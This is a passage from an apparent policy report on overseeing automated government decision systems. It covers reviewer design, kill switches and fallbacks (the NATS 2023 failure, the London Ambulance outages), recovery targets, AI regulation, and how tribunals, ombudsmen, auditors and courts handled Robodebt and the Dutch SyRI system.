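An agency that keeps individual review can do much to improve it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having an official in the process is not enough by itself. They describe three increasingly demanding goals for people overseeing a system: taking over when it fails, finding its wrong outputs, and working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. An agency should decide which of these it expects, because each needs different skills and tools. The city's reviewers need to find wrong outputs, and they can be useful even if they and the system together never outperform the better of the two.

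The framework is a design guide that draws on psychology, law, computer science and other fields, and it does not test whether oversight built this way works. Some specific measures have more direct support. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice if they first judged the case without it. The Dutch draft guidance suggests judging first for some files.

The Allegheny County case suggests that reviewers also need information the system lacks, since the hotline workers there knew what the caller had said. An official who sees only the 15 or so facts that produced a fraud score can do little more than repeat the calculation. Being able to phone the applicant or read the original letters would let the official add new evidence. Such access is probably more useful than a better explanation of the score, since the experiments on explanations have been disappointing.

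The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The city's reviewers may never learn that a claim they cleared was fraudulent, and they learn that they wrongly confirmed a flag only if the applicant objects. The city could have investigators recheck a random sample of cleared and confirmed flags and show reviewers the results each month. It should also examine overrides for bias, because some of the professionals in the study had overridden the AI to favour applicants they already preferred.

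A council may need its supplier's help to make such changes. Digital leads told Lyu and colleagues that suppliers were often slow to respond when councils asked for new features. If the supplier's screen always shows the score first, officials cannot easily form their own view before seeing it. An agency should therefore test the review screen with caseworkers before it signs a contract.

Gaube and colleagues also recommend separate layers of oversight. In the city, caseworkers would correct individual claims as they arrive, while a technical team would look for patterns across thousands of claims and change the model. A compliance officer would check whether the service met its legal duties and could demand changes.

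Preventing false flags can help applicants as much as improving review does. If the city trained its reviewers to clear 80% of the 4,900 false flags instead of 60%, the number of honest applicants who lost their payments would fall from 1,960 to 980. Halving the number of false flags to 2,450 would have the same effect if reviewers still cleared 60%. It would also save about 817 hours of review a month, the work of nearly seven officials, who could use the time to phone applicants whose claims remained in doubt.

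## How a failing system is stopped and replaced

When software gets thousands of claims wrong at once, officials cannot correct them one at a time, so the agency has to stop the software and switch to a fallback mode.

Traffic signals are a simple example. If adaptive software such as Surtrac fails, or its detectors do, the roadside controller can return to fixed timings stored for each time of day. If a separate monitoring device finds that two conflicting directions both have a green light, it makes the signals flash. In the United States, flashing red on every approach means drivers stop and take turns. Each fallback needs less information and lets fewer cars through, but the junction stays usable.

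The monitoring device doesn't depend on the controller, so a controller fault doesn't disable it. But it checks only for dangerous combinations of lights, so it won't intervene if the software gives an empty side street long green phases all day.

### Detecting a failure

Plausible wrong results are much harder to detect than an outage, which is easy to notice because results stop arriving. Suppose the invented city redesigns its application form, and the model starts to read some self-employed people's yearly income as monthly income. Each decision still looks normal. The city receives 2,500 applications each working day, so if the fault affects 2% of them for three weeks (15 working days), the model will have made 750 faulty decisions.

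Alarms for an unusual total number of flags might miss this, because a fault can add flags in one group and remove them in another. The city could also submit a few invented claims with known answers every morning. Staff would have to enter them through the live form, since test claims stored in the old format would skip the faulty step.

### Who may stop the system

An interviewee in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* says a shutdown plan should specify who has the authority to act, what triggers a stop, what the fallback is, and who informs the regulator and customers. The interviewee does not consider a kill switch a control unless it has been tested in production.

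In the city, a duty officer should be able to stop the model without asking the head of the benefits programme, who may have promised savings from it. The officer would still face a difficult choice. If staff can handle only 300 applications a day by hand, stopping the model entirely delays 2,200 people a day, while leaving it running allows the income fault to produce 50 faulty decisions a day.

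The officer could avoid much of this dilemma with a partial stop, which would let the model continue to approve claims but not stop payments. The fault could then no longer take away anyone's income. The city would have to build this option in advance, because a single on-off switch can only shut down the whole model.

An agent needs a different kind of off switch, because telling a failing agent to stop relies on the software that is failing. It is safer to withdraw the agent's access to the payment system and cancel any letters or payments it has already scheduled.

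### The air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that controls air traffic across UK airspace, had a backup system that failed for the same reason as its main one. The main system used software without machine learning to convert airlines' flight plans into data for controllers' screens. The backup ran in a separate room with its own power supply and data feed, but used the same software on the same type of hardware.

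At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software had to work out where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. The airline's original plan did not list the exit point, so the software searched the plan for another waypoint nearby and found the code DVL. That code is used for Deauville, in France, near the edge of UK airspace, but in the airline's plan it referred to Devil's Lake, in North Dakota.

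The software had therefore constructed a flight that left UK airspace before entering it. It disconnected itself to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same result, and disconnected too. Both disconnected in less than 20 seconds, according to NATS.

A NATS design document described how to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when writing the code. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains that only an unusual combination of route and waypoints could trigger the fault. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering that combination.

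#### Six hours without automatic processing

Controllers still had four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes and times. Staff at seven terminals entered updates by hand. They could process about 60 flight plans an hour, while the software handled 800 in a busy hour. NATS therefore limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then to 60, and then to 30 from 13:00.

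Engineers tried to restart the system, but the message switch that fed it kept the faulty plan at the front of its queue and sent it again after each restart. A more specialised engineer was on call at home and, after remote attempts failed, took an hour and a half to reach the site. The team contacted its own design expert after more than three hours and the supplier after more than four.

The supplier's engineers joined at 12:39 and by 12:58 had told staff how to move the faulty plan into a separate queue. Nobody yet knew why the plan had caused the failure. NATS ran test plans, resumed automatic processing at 14:27 and lifted the last flight restrictions at 18:03.

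The Civil Aviation Authority's independent review panel estimated that the failure cost roughly £75 million to £100 million in total. It affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, some for several days. It caused no reported safety incidents, because NATS could keep aircraft on the ground until controllers had reliable data.

NATS estimated that enough extra staff to provide 80% of the software's capacity by hand would cost £10.75 million a year. They would have to prevent a failure of this size every seven to nine years to pay for themselves, and NATS expected so much manual entry to introduce dangerous errors. The panel agreed that hiring them was not worthwhile, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements. Calling the supplier earlier would have cost very little and could have saved hours. NATS had divided decisions among several teams, and its investigation concluded that one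 person overseeing the whole incident might have made that call sooner.

### When one fault disables both systems

The failure at NATS was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both the main system and its backup. Even if only a small share of faults are of this kind, a backup gives much less protection.

Suppose two systems are each out of action on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both are out on 0.01% of days (1% × 1%), or about once in 27 years. Now suppose a tenth of each system's failures have a shared cause. These shared failures disable both systems on 0.1% of days. Each system also fails separately on 0.9% of days, and these separate failures coincide on another 0.0081% of days (0.9% × 0.9%). Both systems are therefore out on about 0.11% of days, or roughly once every two and a half years.

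A more reliable backup would barely reduce the number of days when both systems are out. Even if the backup never failed by itself, both would still be out on 0.1% of days because some failures affect both systems. Halving the share of such failures from a tenth to a twentieth would reduce the total to about 0.06% of days.

An agency can reduce the faults a backup shares with the main system by using different software for the backup. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but considered it too expensive for flight plans. A simpler protection is to keep the input that stopped the main system away from the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed with hindsight that the design should have done this. NATS pointed out that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were at fault, and losing a plan could corrupt later updates to it. This is easier for a benefits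 agency, which can usually set one claim aside without affecting the others.

Systems with different software can still share a building or supplier. In *Governing with AI*, Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues describe a 2025 fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service that disabled 647 government systems and left some essential services unavailable for weeks. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and emergency services. If the city buys its main model and its backup from different companies, it should also ask whether both run in the same data centre.

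### London's ambulances return to paper

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service had a new dispatch system, conventional software that tracked ambulances and proposed which one to send. The system kept running while its results got worse, and managers had removed the paper records that helped staff correct it.

Staff had used parts of the system for months alongside printed call slips. On 26 October the service stopped using paper, rearranged the control room and told staff to rely on the computer's proposals. The system needed nearly perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Because of radio problems and wrongly reported statuses, it often lacked this information, so it sent two ambulances to one incident or overlooked the nearest one.

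Each mistake caused more work. Error messages filled the screens and slowed the system, and people who were still waiting rang again. At the worst point, callers waited an average of about ten minutes for an answer. According to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), the system did not fail in a technical sense on 26 or 27 October, so an alarm that only checked whether the computer was running would not have gone off.

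On 4 November a minor programming error crashed the system. Nobody had adequately tested the automatic switch to the backup, and the whole system went down. Operators went back to pen and paper, as The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* recounts. Newspapers had linked the October breakdown to deaths, but the inquiry noted that no coroner's court had attributed a death to a late ambulance.

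In 1992 the ambulance dispatch service could fall back on paper partly because its staff had worked with it until a few days before. NATS staff, by contrast, normally used manual entry only to correct the few flight plans that the software rejected. Ambulances cannot wait for a repair as aircraft on the ground can, so the dispatch service needed a fallback that could handle nearly all its work.

#### The same fallback in 2017

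The ambulance service used paper again when a later dispatch system failed early on New Year's Day 2017. A software upgrade 18 months earlier had stopped a database from clearing deleted records properly, and the system slowed until it was unusable. Staff had trained regularly on the paper method, but the service receives more than 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 a.m. on New Year's Day, compared with 700 or 800 on a normal night.

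When the London Ambulance Service's computer dispatch system failed on New Year's Day 2017, staff using paper could not keep up with the calls. Other emergency services answered 494 calls, and neighbouring ambulance services were too busy to help much. The computer was available again within 90 minutes, but staff needed another four hours to enter the paper records and return to normal. According to the service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), one patient who died may have received treatment late because of the volume of calls and the manual system. The report left it to the coroner to decide whether any delay affected the outcome.

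That April, the service went back to paper during planned maintenance on a quiet night and found no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances. An agency that tests its fallback only on quiet nights will learn little about how the fallback would work on the busiest night.

### How staff lose the skill to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why manual fallbacks tend to get worse as automation improves. Designers automate the routine work and leave people the situations the machine cannot handle. But people learn to handle difficult cases by doing routine ones, so someone who seldom practises becomes slower and less accurate, and then has to take over when the work is hardest.

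Bainbridge also observed that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. In the invented city, caseworkers hired after the model's launch might know how to confirm or lift a flag without ever having assessed a whole application.

Staff at Prestwick, NATS's other control centre, had terminals for minor edits but no training in entering full flight plans, so they could not add to the capacity for manual entry. In London, the 1993 inquiry found that staff had trained on the new system itself so long before its delayed launch that they had forgotten some of what they had learned.

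After the 2017 failure, reviewers recommended refresher training for control staff and ambulance crews, and cards listing the details that staff must record on paper. The city could go further and have each caseworker decide some ordinary applications without the model every week. This would take up working time even when nothing was wrong, but it would also give the city recent human decisions to test the model against.

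### Choosing a fallback

The best fallback depends on what has failed. An agency may not know this at first, so it needs more than one option.

| Fallback | When it helps | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | An update caused the fault | The form or data changed, and the old version misreads them too |
| Fixed rules | Claims are simple and the data are reliable | Circumstances are unusual, or the rule itself is wrong |
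| Another vendor's model | The first vendor's product is faulty or unavailable | Both models depend on the same data, cloud provider or underlying model |
| Manual work | Claims are urgent or complicated | There are too many claims, or staff are out of practice |
| Suspension with payments continued | Nobody yet knows the cause | New applicants have no payment to continue |

Restoring an earlier version is usually the quickest option, but it would not solve the city's income problem if that version also misread the new form. Another vendor's model might read the form correctly. However, the city would have to test it as thoroughly as the first, update it whenever the rules changed and pay for it while it was idle.

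Fixed rules can handle the full volume of claims, but Robodebt and MiDAS show how much harm they can do. The city could reduce this risk by letting the rules approve simple claims but not refuse any, and having staff decide the rest.

Continuing payments protects people most while officials look for the cause. To help new applicants as well, the city could pay them provisionally. In a five-day stop it would receive 12,500 applications, about 250 of them fraudulent. The city would pay 70 of those with the model and its reviewers working normally, so provisional payment would mean paying about 180 more fraudulent claims. The city would also pay about 490 honest applicants whose payments the normal process would have wrongly stopped.

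On these figures, honest applicants would fare better during the suspension than before it. But some honest people apply for benefits they are not entitled to, and provisional payments could leave them in debt. The city should decide in advance whether it would reclaim the money, and should tell applicants before it pays them.

A combination would probably work best. The city could continue existing payments, use fixed rules to approve renewals where nothing has changed, and have caseworkers handle new applicants who have no other income.

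### Open cases and the backlog

When the system stops, some cases are partly complete. An agent may have written to an applicant but not yet recorded the letter, or changed a payment without sending the explanation. Officials need a list of these cases showing the last completed step in each, so that they don't repeat a payment or miss a deadline.

They also need to match manual decisions to the right electronic records later. The reviewers of the 2017 ambulance failure recommended entering the paper form's unique number in the call log, because adding computer-generated numbers afterwards could link records to the wrong calls. In the city, a missing claim number could lead the restarted model to decide a claim that an official had already settled.

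The backlog grows quickly while the model is stopped. If staff handle 300 of the 2,500 applications that arrive each day, 2,200 remain, and after five days the backlog is 11,000. The restarted model could score all of these overnight, but officials would still have to check its flags and contact applicants. If the service can complete 500 more applications a day than it receives, clearing the backlog will take 22 working days, or more than four days for each day of stoppage.

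Extra capacity after the restart helps more than the same capacity during the stop. If staff handled 600 applications a day by hand during the stop instead of 300, the backlog would be 9,500 and take 19 days to clear. If the service instead completed 1,000 extra applications a day after the restart, it would clear the original backlog of 11,000 in 11 days.

The order in which the city handles applications determines who waits. If it decides new applications first and uses only spare capacity for old ones, the last person in the backlog waits 22 working days, or more than a month. If it takes all applications in order of arrival, nobody waits more than about four and a half working days, but people who apply after the restart also face delays. Order of arrival is fairer, with exceptions for people who have no money for food or rent.

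### Correcting decisions already made

Stopping the software does not undo what it has done. Letters demanding money may already be in the post, and another system may be deducting debts from people's wages. The city has to halt those actions separately until officials know which decisions were wrong.

The city could find the 750 decisions affected by the income fault by running all 37,500 applications from those three weeks through a corrected version and looking for changed results. Officials would then decide the changed cases and check a random sample of the others in case the correction had missed something. The city can do this only if it has kept the original applications and a record of which version handled each one.

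The city should contact affected people and pay what it owes without waiting for complaints, because applicants cannot be expected to work out that the model misread a field. Correcting past decisions can take much longer than repairing the system. Michigan ended MiDAS's fully automated fraud findings in 2015 but did not settle the class action over them until 2022.

Restoring an old copy of the database is a poor shortcut because it would remove three weeks of correct decisions and new applications along with the mistakes.

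### Recovery targets

The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Citywide Technology Resilience Standard* (2023) requires city departments to set two targets for each system. The recovery time objective is the longest the department can tolerate waiting for the system to return to normal use. The recovery point objective is the most data the department can tolerate losing, measured in time. For example, if a system must not lose more than 15 minutes of transactions, the department has to copy its data at least every 15 minutes.

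| Tier | Recovery time | Maximum data loss | Required test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 4 hours | Less than 15 minutes | Switch to the backup and back, or run both in parallel, every year |
| 2 | 4 to 24 hours | Less than 1 hour | The same, every two years |
| 3 | Less than 14 days | Less than 14 days | Restore from stored data every two to three years |
| 4 | Less than 30 days | Less than 30 days | Restore from stored data every two to three years |

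A department's head and its technology director approve the analysis that places each system in a tier. If the invented city placed the benefits model in Tier 3, a stop of almost 14 days would meet the target. The ten working days lost would leave 22,000 applications waiting, and the city would need 44 more working days to clear them.

Whether a system meets its recovery target also depends on how recovery is defined. In 2017, London's ambulance computer was available again within 90 minutes, but the service took about five and a half hours to return to normal. That recovery would meet San Francisco's four-hour target for Tier 1 only if the target measured when the computer became available.

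These targets are much better suited to outages than to wrong results. San Francisco requires "mirrored systems" at a second site for Tier 1, which would protect a department from a fire at its main site. But mirrored systems run the same software, as NATS's did, and would probably repeat the error. A department could add a third target for how long a system may produce wrong results before someone notices.

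### Conditions for a restart

Before resuming automatic processing, NATS ran test flight plans and checked the results for accuracy. It then relaxed the flight limits over more than two and a half hours. NATS restarted the system without understanding the underlying fault, which was reasonable because engineers had isolated the flight plan that triggered it. NATS installed a permanent fix about three weeks later.

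The London Ambulance Service was also right to delay a restart in April 2017. Tests during planned maintenance showed that an upgrade had not fully worked, so the service returned to the previous stable version and kept working on paper until 13:30. A later review by the service and its supplier found that adequate testing beforehand would have revealed the incompatibility.

The city could require its model to pass the following checks before it regains the power to stop payments:

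- It gives correct results on the claims that exposed the fault and on the fixed set of past claims.
- It scores a day's new applications without affecting them, and officials find no sign of the fault.
- Staff have entered every manual decision and checked for duplicates.
- An official who does not run the benefits programme approves the restart in writing.

For the first week, officials could examine every claim the model flags and a larger random sample of the claims it approves. The duty officer who can stop the model quickly should not be able to restart it alone.

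### Stop and fallback clauses

EU, Canadian and US rules all deal with failure, but they say little about how the service should continue.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the stop function of a high-risk system must bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define that state for each service. For a benefits system, it should mean that people still receive their payments, since a technically safe stop can leave them without income. Article 15 lets providers make systems robust through backup or fail-safe plans but does not require every system to have one.

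Article 26 places a stronger duty on the agency that uses the system. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This covers wrong results that look plausible as well as outages. Article 26 also applies only from December 2027.

The April 2023 text of Canada's directive requires contingency plans or backup systems in case the automated system is unavailable, but only at Levels III and IV, not at Levels I and II, where software may decide alone. The single mitigation point that moved the city's model down to Level II would therefore also remove this requirement.

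The US memorandum M-25-21 calls for a fail-safe where practicable but leaves each agency to decide what the fail-safe does and how quickly it must work. An agency could satisfy the wording with a switch that stops the model, even if it had no staff to process claims in the model's place.

None of these clauses requires an agency to rehearse the handover, but San Francisco's standard sets a schedule of tests. It also calls for recovery targets and test reports in departments' supplier contracts.

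### The survey of federal shutdown procedures

A March 2026 survey by the research firm Market Connections found that 29% of US federal agencies had a documented kill switch procedure for AI agents. The figure has been widely repeated, including by PYMNTS, and suggests that most agencies could not stop an agent in an orderly way.

ServiceNow, a software company, sponsored the survey. Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), the two-page paper presenting the results, recommends a "control tower" that brings agents and older systems together on one platform. ServiceNow's federal technology chief also recommended an "AI control tower" when the results came out. The company therefore had a commercial reason to emphasise gaps in agencies' controls, although this does not make the survey answers false.

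The paper does not give the sample size or the wording of the questions, but GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026) reports that more than 200 government technology executives took part. The article discloses that GovExec owns Market Connections. Several executives may have worked for the same agency, so 29% of respondents is not necessarily 29% of agencies.

The figure is also weak evidence about agencies that already use agents. Only 15% of respondents said their agencies had fully or partly implemented them, and another 22% were running pilots. Most of the others were still exploring or planning, and had no agent to switch off. The 29% with a procedure could include nearly all the agencies that needed one, or very few.

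Other answers are hard to reconcile. Only 8% of respondents reported a defined framework for responding to incidents, but 84% had documented escalation policies and 79% held structured reviews after incidents. Some answers may have described general technology procedures, and others rules for agents. The survey is reasonable evidence that many agencies lack written shutdown plans for agents, but it does not show how many of the agents in use could not be stopped. Finding out would require asking agencies with live agents when they last switched one off, who gave the order and how the service continued.

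## How auditors, ombudsmen and courts check these systems

Auditors, ombudsmen and courts have legal powers to question an agency about its software, and the agency usually has to answer. They can therefore act as the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability. But each has only some of the powers it would need to stop a harmful system. Australia's Robodebt scheme came before several of these bodies and still ran for more than four years.

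### Powers and speed

An Australian who disagrees with a benefits decision can take it to a tribunal, which decides the case afresh. The tribunal can consider evidence the agency never had, and its ruling binds the agency in that case. A court normally asks only whether the decision was lawful, and sends an unlawful one back to the agency. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), tribunal review is free for benefits cases, and most people who apply to the tribunal have no lawyer.

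An ombudsman can investigate a whole system, even without a complaint, but can only recommend changes. An audit office also chooses what to examine and reports to a parliament or council. A royal commission is a temporary inquiry that can compel people to hand over documents and testify.

| Body | What it examines | What it can order | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | One person's case | A new decision for that person | Median of 16 weeks (Australian benefits agency, 2023–24) |
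| Ombudsman | Complaints, or a whole system | No remedy; it recommends | About 3 months (Robodebt, 2017) |
| Audit office | Any system it selects | No remedy; it reports to elected members | Depends on the audit |
| Court | Whether a decision or a law is lawful | An end to an unlawful practice, or damages | 19 months to a first settlement (Robodebt class action) |
| Royal commission | Whatever the government asks it to examine | Evidence, but no remedy | 11 months (Robodebt) |

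### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt's fixed rule spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights, but benefits depended on what the person actually earned in each one.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December and then lost her job. She claimed benefits from January to June and correctly reported no earnings. The software spread her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she seemed to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Unless she could disprove this, perhaps with payslips from years earlier, the government demanded some or all of the benefits back.

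The Department of Human Services, which ran Robodebt, had compared tax and benefits records for years. The comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. They could require employers to supply pay records. Under Robodebt, the department stopped using that power and left people to find the evidence themselves. This allowed it to plan 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, almost 40 times as many as before, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017).

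*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, calls the Robodebt scheme "a fiasco in public administration". According to the judgment, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each on average.

### The warning that Cabinet did not see

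In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the proposal would need new legislation.

The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging. It claimed that no legislation was needed and that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. Ministers who relied on the papers could not have known the plan had a legal problem, so the government's own check failed before any outside body was involved.

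### Hundreds of rulings, one case at a time

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal began to question averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five rulings explaining why Robodebt was unlawful. The Royal Commission later found at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had rejected averaging, according to the minister's account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

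Each ruling settled one person's debt, and the department kept averaging for everyone else. If it thought Carney was wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but those cases would have become public, while first-tier rulings generally did not, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. By not appealing, the department could reject the tribunal's reasoning without publicity.

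The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read the key 2017 ruling and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). Even so, the department did not need one person to read them all. If staff had recorded why it lost each case, they could have counted the cases that concerned averaging.

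The problem continued after Robodebt. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four large agencies in 2024, none had published an agency-wide commitment to learn from tribunal rulings, and some left that work mainly to their lawyers. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how Social Services recalculated debts affected by a related practice, income apportionment. Two months later the department announced that it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's.

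### The Ombudsman's 2017 report

The Ombudsman's office opened its own investigation in January 2017, after a rise in complaints. It told the Parliament of Australia that it had counted 331 complaints about Robodebt in the five months to March 2017. The department had sent Robodebt notices to 126,571 people in 2016, or roughly 380 people for every complaint, although the two periods do not match exactly.

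Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how many people a system has harmed. In the invented city, 1,960 honest applicants a month lose their payments even after officials review the flags. At the Robodebt rate, about five of them would complain to an ombudsman. An auditor who sampled 100 of the 2,680 stopped payments at random would expect about 73 to belong to honest applicants.

Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published his report on 10 April 2017. His staff had visited the department, read key documents and investigated individual complaints. They found that letters were unclear and lacked the compliance team's phone number, that the department's staff were poorly trained, and that the software automatically added a 10% recovery fee in some cases. The department accepted all eight of the report's recommendations.

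Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". But if someone had not replied, DHS might have only the tax office's income figure. The software could divide that figure correctly and still get the person's fortnightly earnings wrong. Glenn recognised that averaging overstated some debts, but he concentrated on helping people supply better information and did not challenge the averaging rule.

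Officials had also misled the Ombudsman's office. The Royal Commission found that Social Services gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice together with a more favourable one from 2017. The department falsely claimed that the first advice concerned a different proposal, and withheld its instructions to the lawyers, which would have disproved the claim. The Ombudsman could have asked for those instructions, but would first have had to suspect that they mattered.

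In April 2019 a follow-up report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. It measured whether the system had become clearer, fairer and easier to use. A department could improve on all three and still demand money that people did not owe.

### How the courts ended averaging

Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019, but the department recalculated it as zero before a judge could decide whether averaging was lawful. An agency can repeat this tactic, because each applicant gets what they asked for and the rule stays in place.

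Deanna Amato brought a second case that year. In November the government agreed to court orders in her favour, after accepting that averaging alone could not establish a debt, according to BTW Media. Because the two sides agreed, no judge had to decide a dispute about the method. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later wrote that the court had found the scheme unlawful, which is right about the effect but omits the government's consent. By then the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had also concluded that parts of the averaging process broke the law.

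The table shows how long averaging continued after each warning or check, including a Senate inquiry that recommended putting the scheme on hold. The inquiry reported on 21 June 2017, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper*.

| Date | Warning or check | Time until averaging stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubt that averaging is lawful | About 5 years |
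| July 2015 | The scheme begins | 4 years 4 months |
| 8 March 2017 | Carney's first ruling | 2 years 8 months |
| 10 April 2017 | The Ombudsman criticises letters, support and planning | 2 years 7 months |
| 21 June 2017 | The Senate inquiry recommends a pause | 2 years 5 months |
| 3 April 2019 | The Ombudsman reports progress | 7 months |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General's advice | About 2 months |
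| November 2019 | The government stops using averaging as the only evidence of a debt | |

The most accurate warnings came early, from lawyers and a tribunal member who had examined the rule itself, but none of them had the power to stop it for everyone.

### The Royal Commission, compensation and corruption findings

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). This gave it far more evidence than the Ombudsman had, but it started almost three years after averaging stopped.

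The final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that agencies that automate decisions publish a plain explanation and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed creating a body with the power to audit automated decisions, publishing important first-tier tribunal rulings, and placing a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. That duty would most directly address the 2017 deception, but it still relies on officials to reveal documents that outsiders don't know about.

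The commission's documents also reopened the compensation case. The Federal Court had approved a class action settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, but the claimants' lawyers had not had access to many of the documents that later came out. These supported a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a second settlement, under which the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more. Up to A$475 million of this is for compensation. The court allowed the company that funded part of the litigation to take a A$35 million commission from that compensation. People who had paid back money can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. They can also ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. If the debts contributed to someone's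 death, some of that person's relatives can claim too.

About 116,000 people registered for the robodebt settlement, which excludes anyone who did not. One objector told the court that poor and vulnerable people were the least likely to realise they had to register. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, 13 years after robodebt began.

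The settlement also means no court has tried the claim against the officials. Beach thought it would have been hard to prove what individual public servants knew, but much easier to hold the government liable for their conduct.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It later investigated, and its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

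The investigators did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial. Compelling people to answer an inquiry can therefore make it harder to punish them afterwards. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal warning had disappeared, which is a failure of ministerial duty but not necessarily corruption.

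The Independent Australia opinion article *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the investigators for hearing all the witnesses in private. They had reasoned that public hearings could prejudice a later prosecution. No prosecution followed, so there was no trial at which the public could hear the evidence either.

### Dutch audits of government algorithms

Audit offices can examine algorithms without first receiving a complaint. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which is an audit office despite its name, examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government, some simple and some complex. It checked who was responsible for each one, how the model and data worked, and how well the organisation handled privacy, security and ethical risks. Three met all the basic requirements. The six that failed included a police system for predicting where crimes would happen,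 which the police had not checked for bias.

A failure in this audit meant that an organisation could not show it had a risk under control, not necessarily that the algorithm had made wrong decisions. The nine algorithms were not a random sample, so the results do not show that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are inadequate. But the auditors examined systems in use and had access to the organisations that ran them, so their findings are stronger than those of a self-assessment survey.

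Rotterdam's local audit office reviewed the city's algorithms in 2021, including the machine-learning model that chose welfare recipients for investigation. It warned that the model could produce biased results, partly because data such as a person's command of Dutch could act as a proxy for their background. It also found that responsibility for algorithms was unclear. The city stopped using the model that year.

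The audit identified a risk of bias but did not measure it. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired measured it two years later, after the city gave them the model and its training data. They could change one fact about an imaginary person, such as sex or language, and see how the score changed. An audit office could run the same test before a model is put into use if it had the staff and the agency gave it the model.

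### SyRI and the cost of secrecy

A court can stop a system without seeing how it works, as happened with SyRI. This Dutch system combined personal data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Authorities used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones, and did not tell residents that it had processed their data.

Civil rights groups sued the Dutch state over SyRI in 2018. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection, so the judges could not establish whether SyRI used simple rules or something more complex. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because it interfered heavily with privacy and had too few safeguards for anyone to check what the system did. The state did not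 appeal, and SyRI ended.

The judges examined the law that authorised SyRI, so they did not need to find that the system had harmed anyone. This protected people much faster than correcting errors one by one. But the judges ruled against the law because its safeguards were weak, and they did not ban fraud models in general. A government could write a law with stronger safeguards and build a similar system.

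### BOSCO and access to source code

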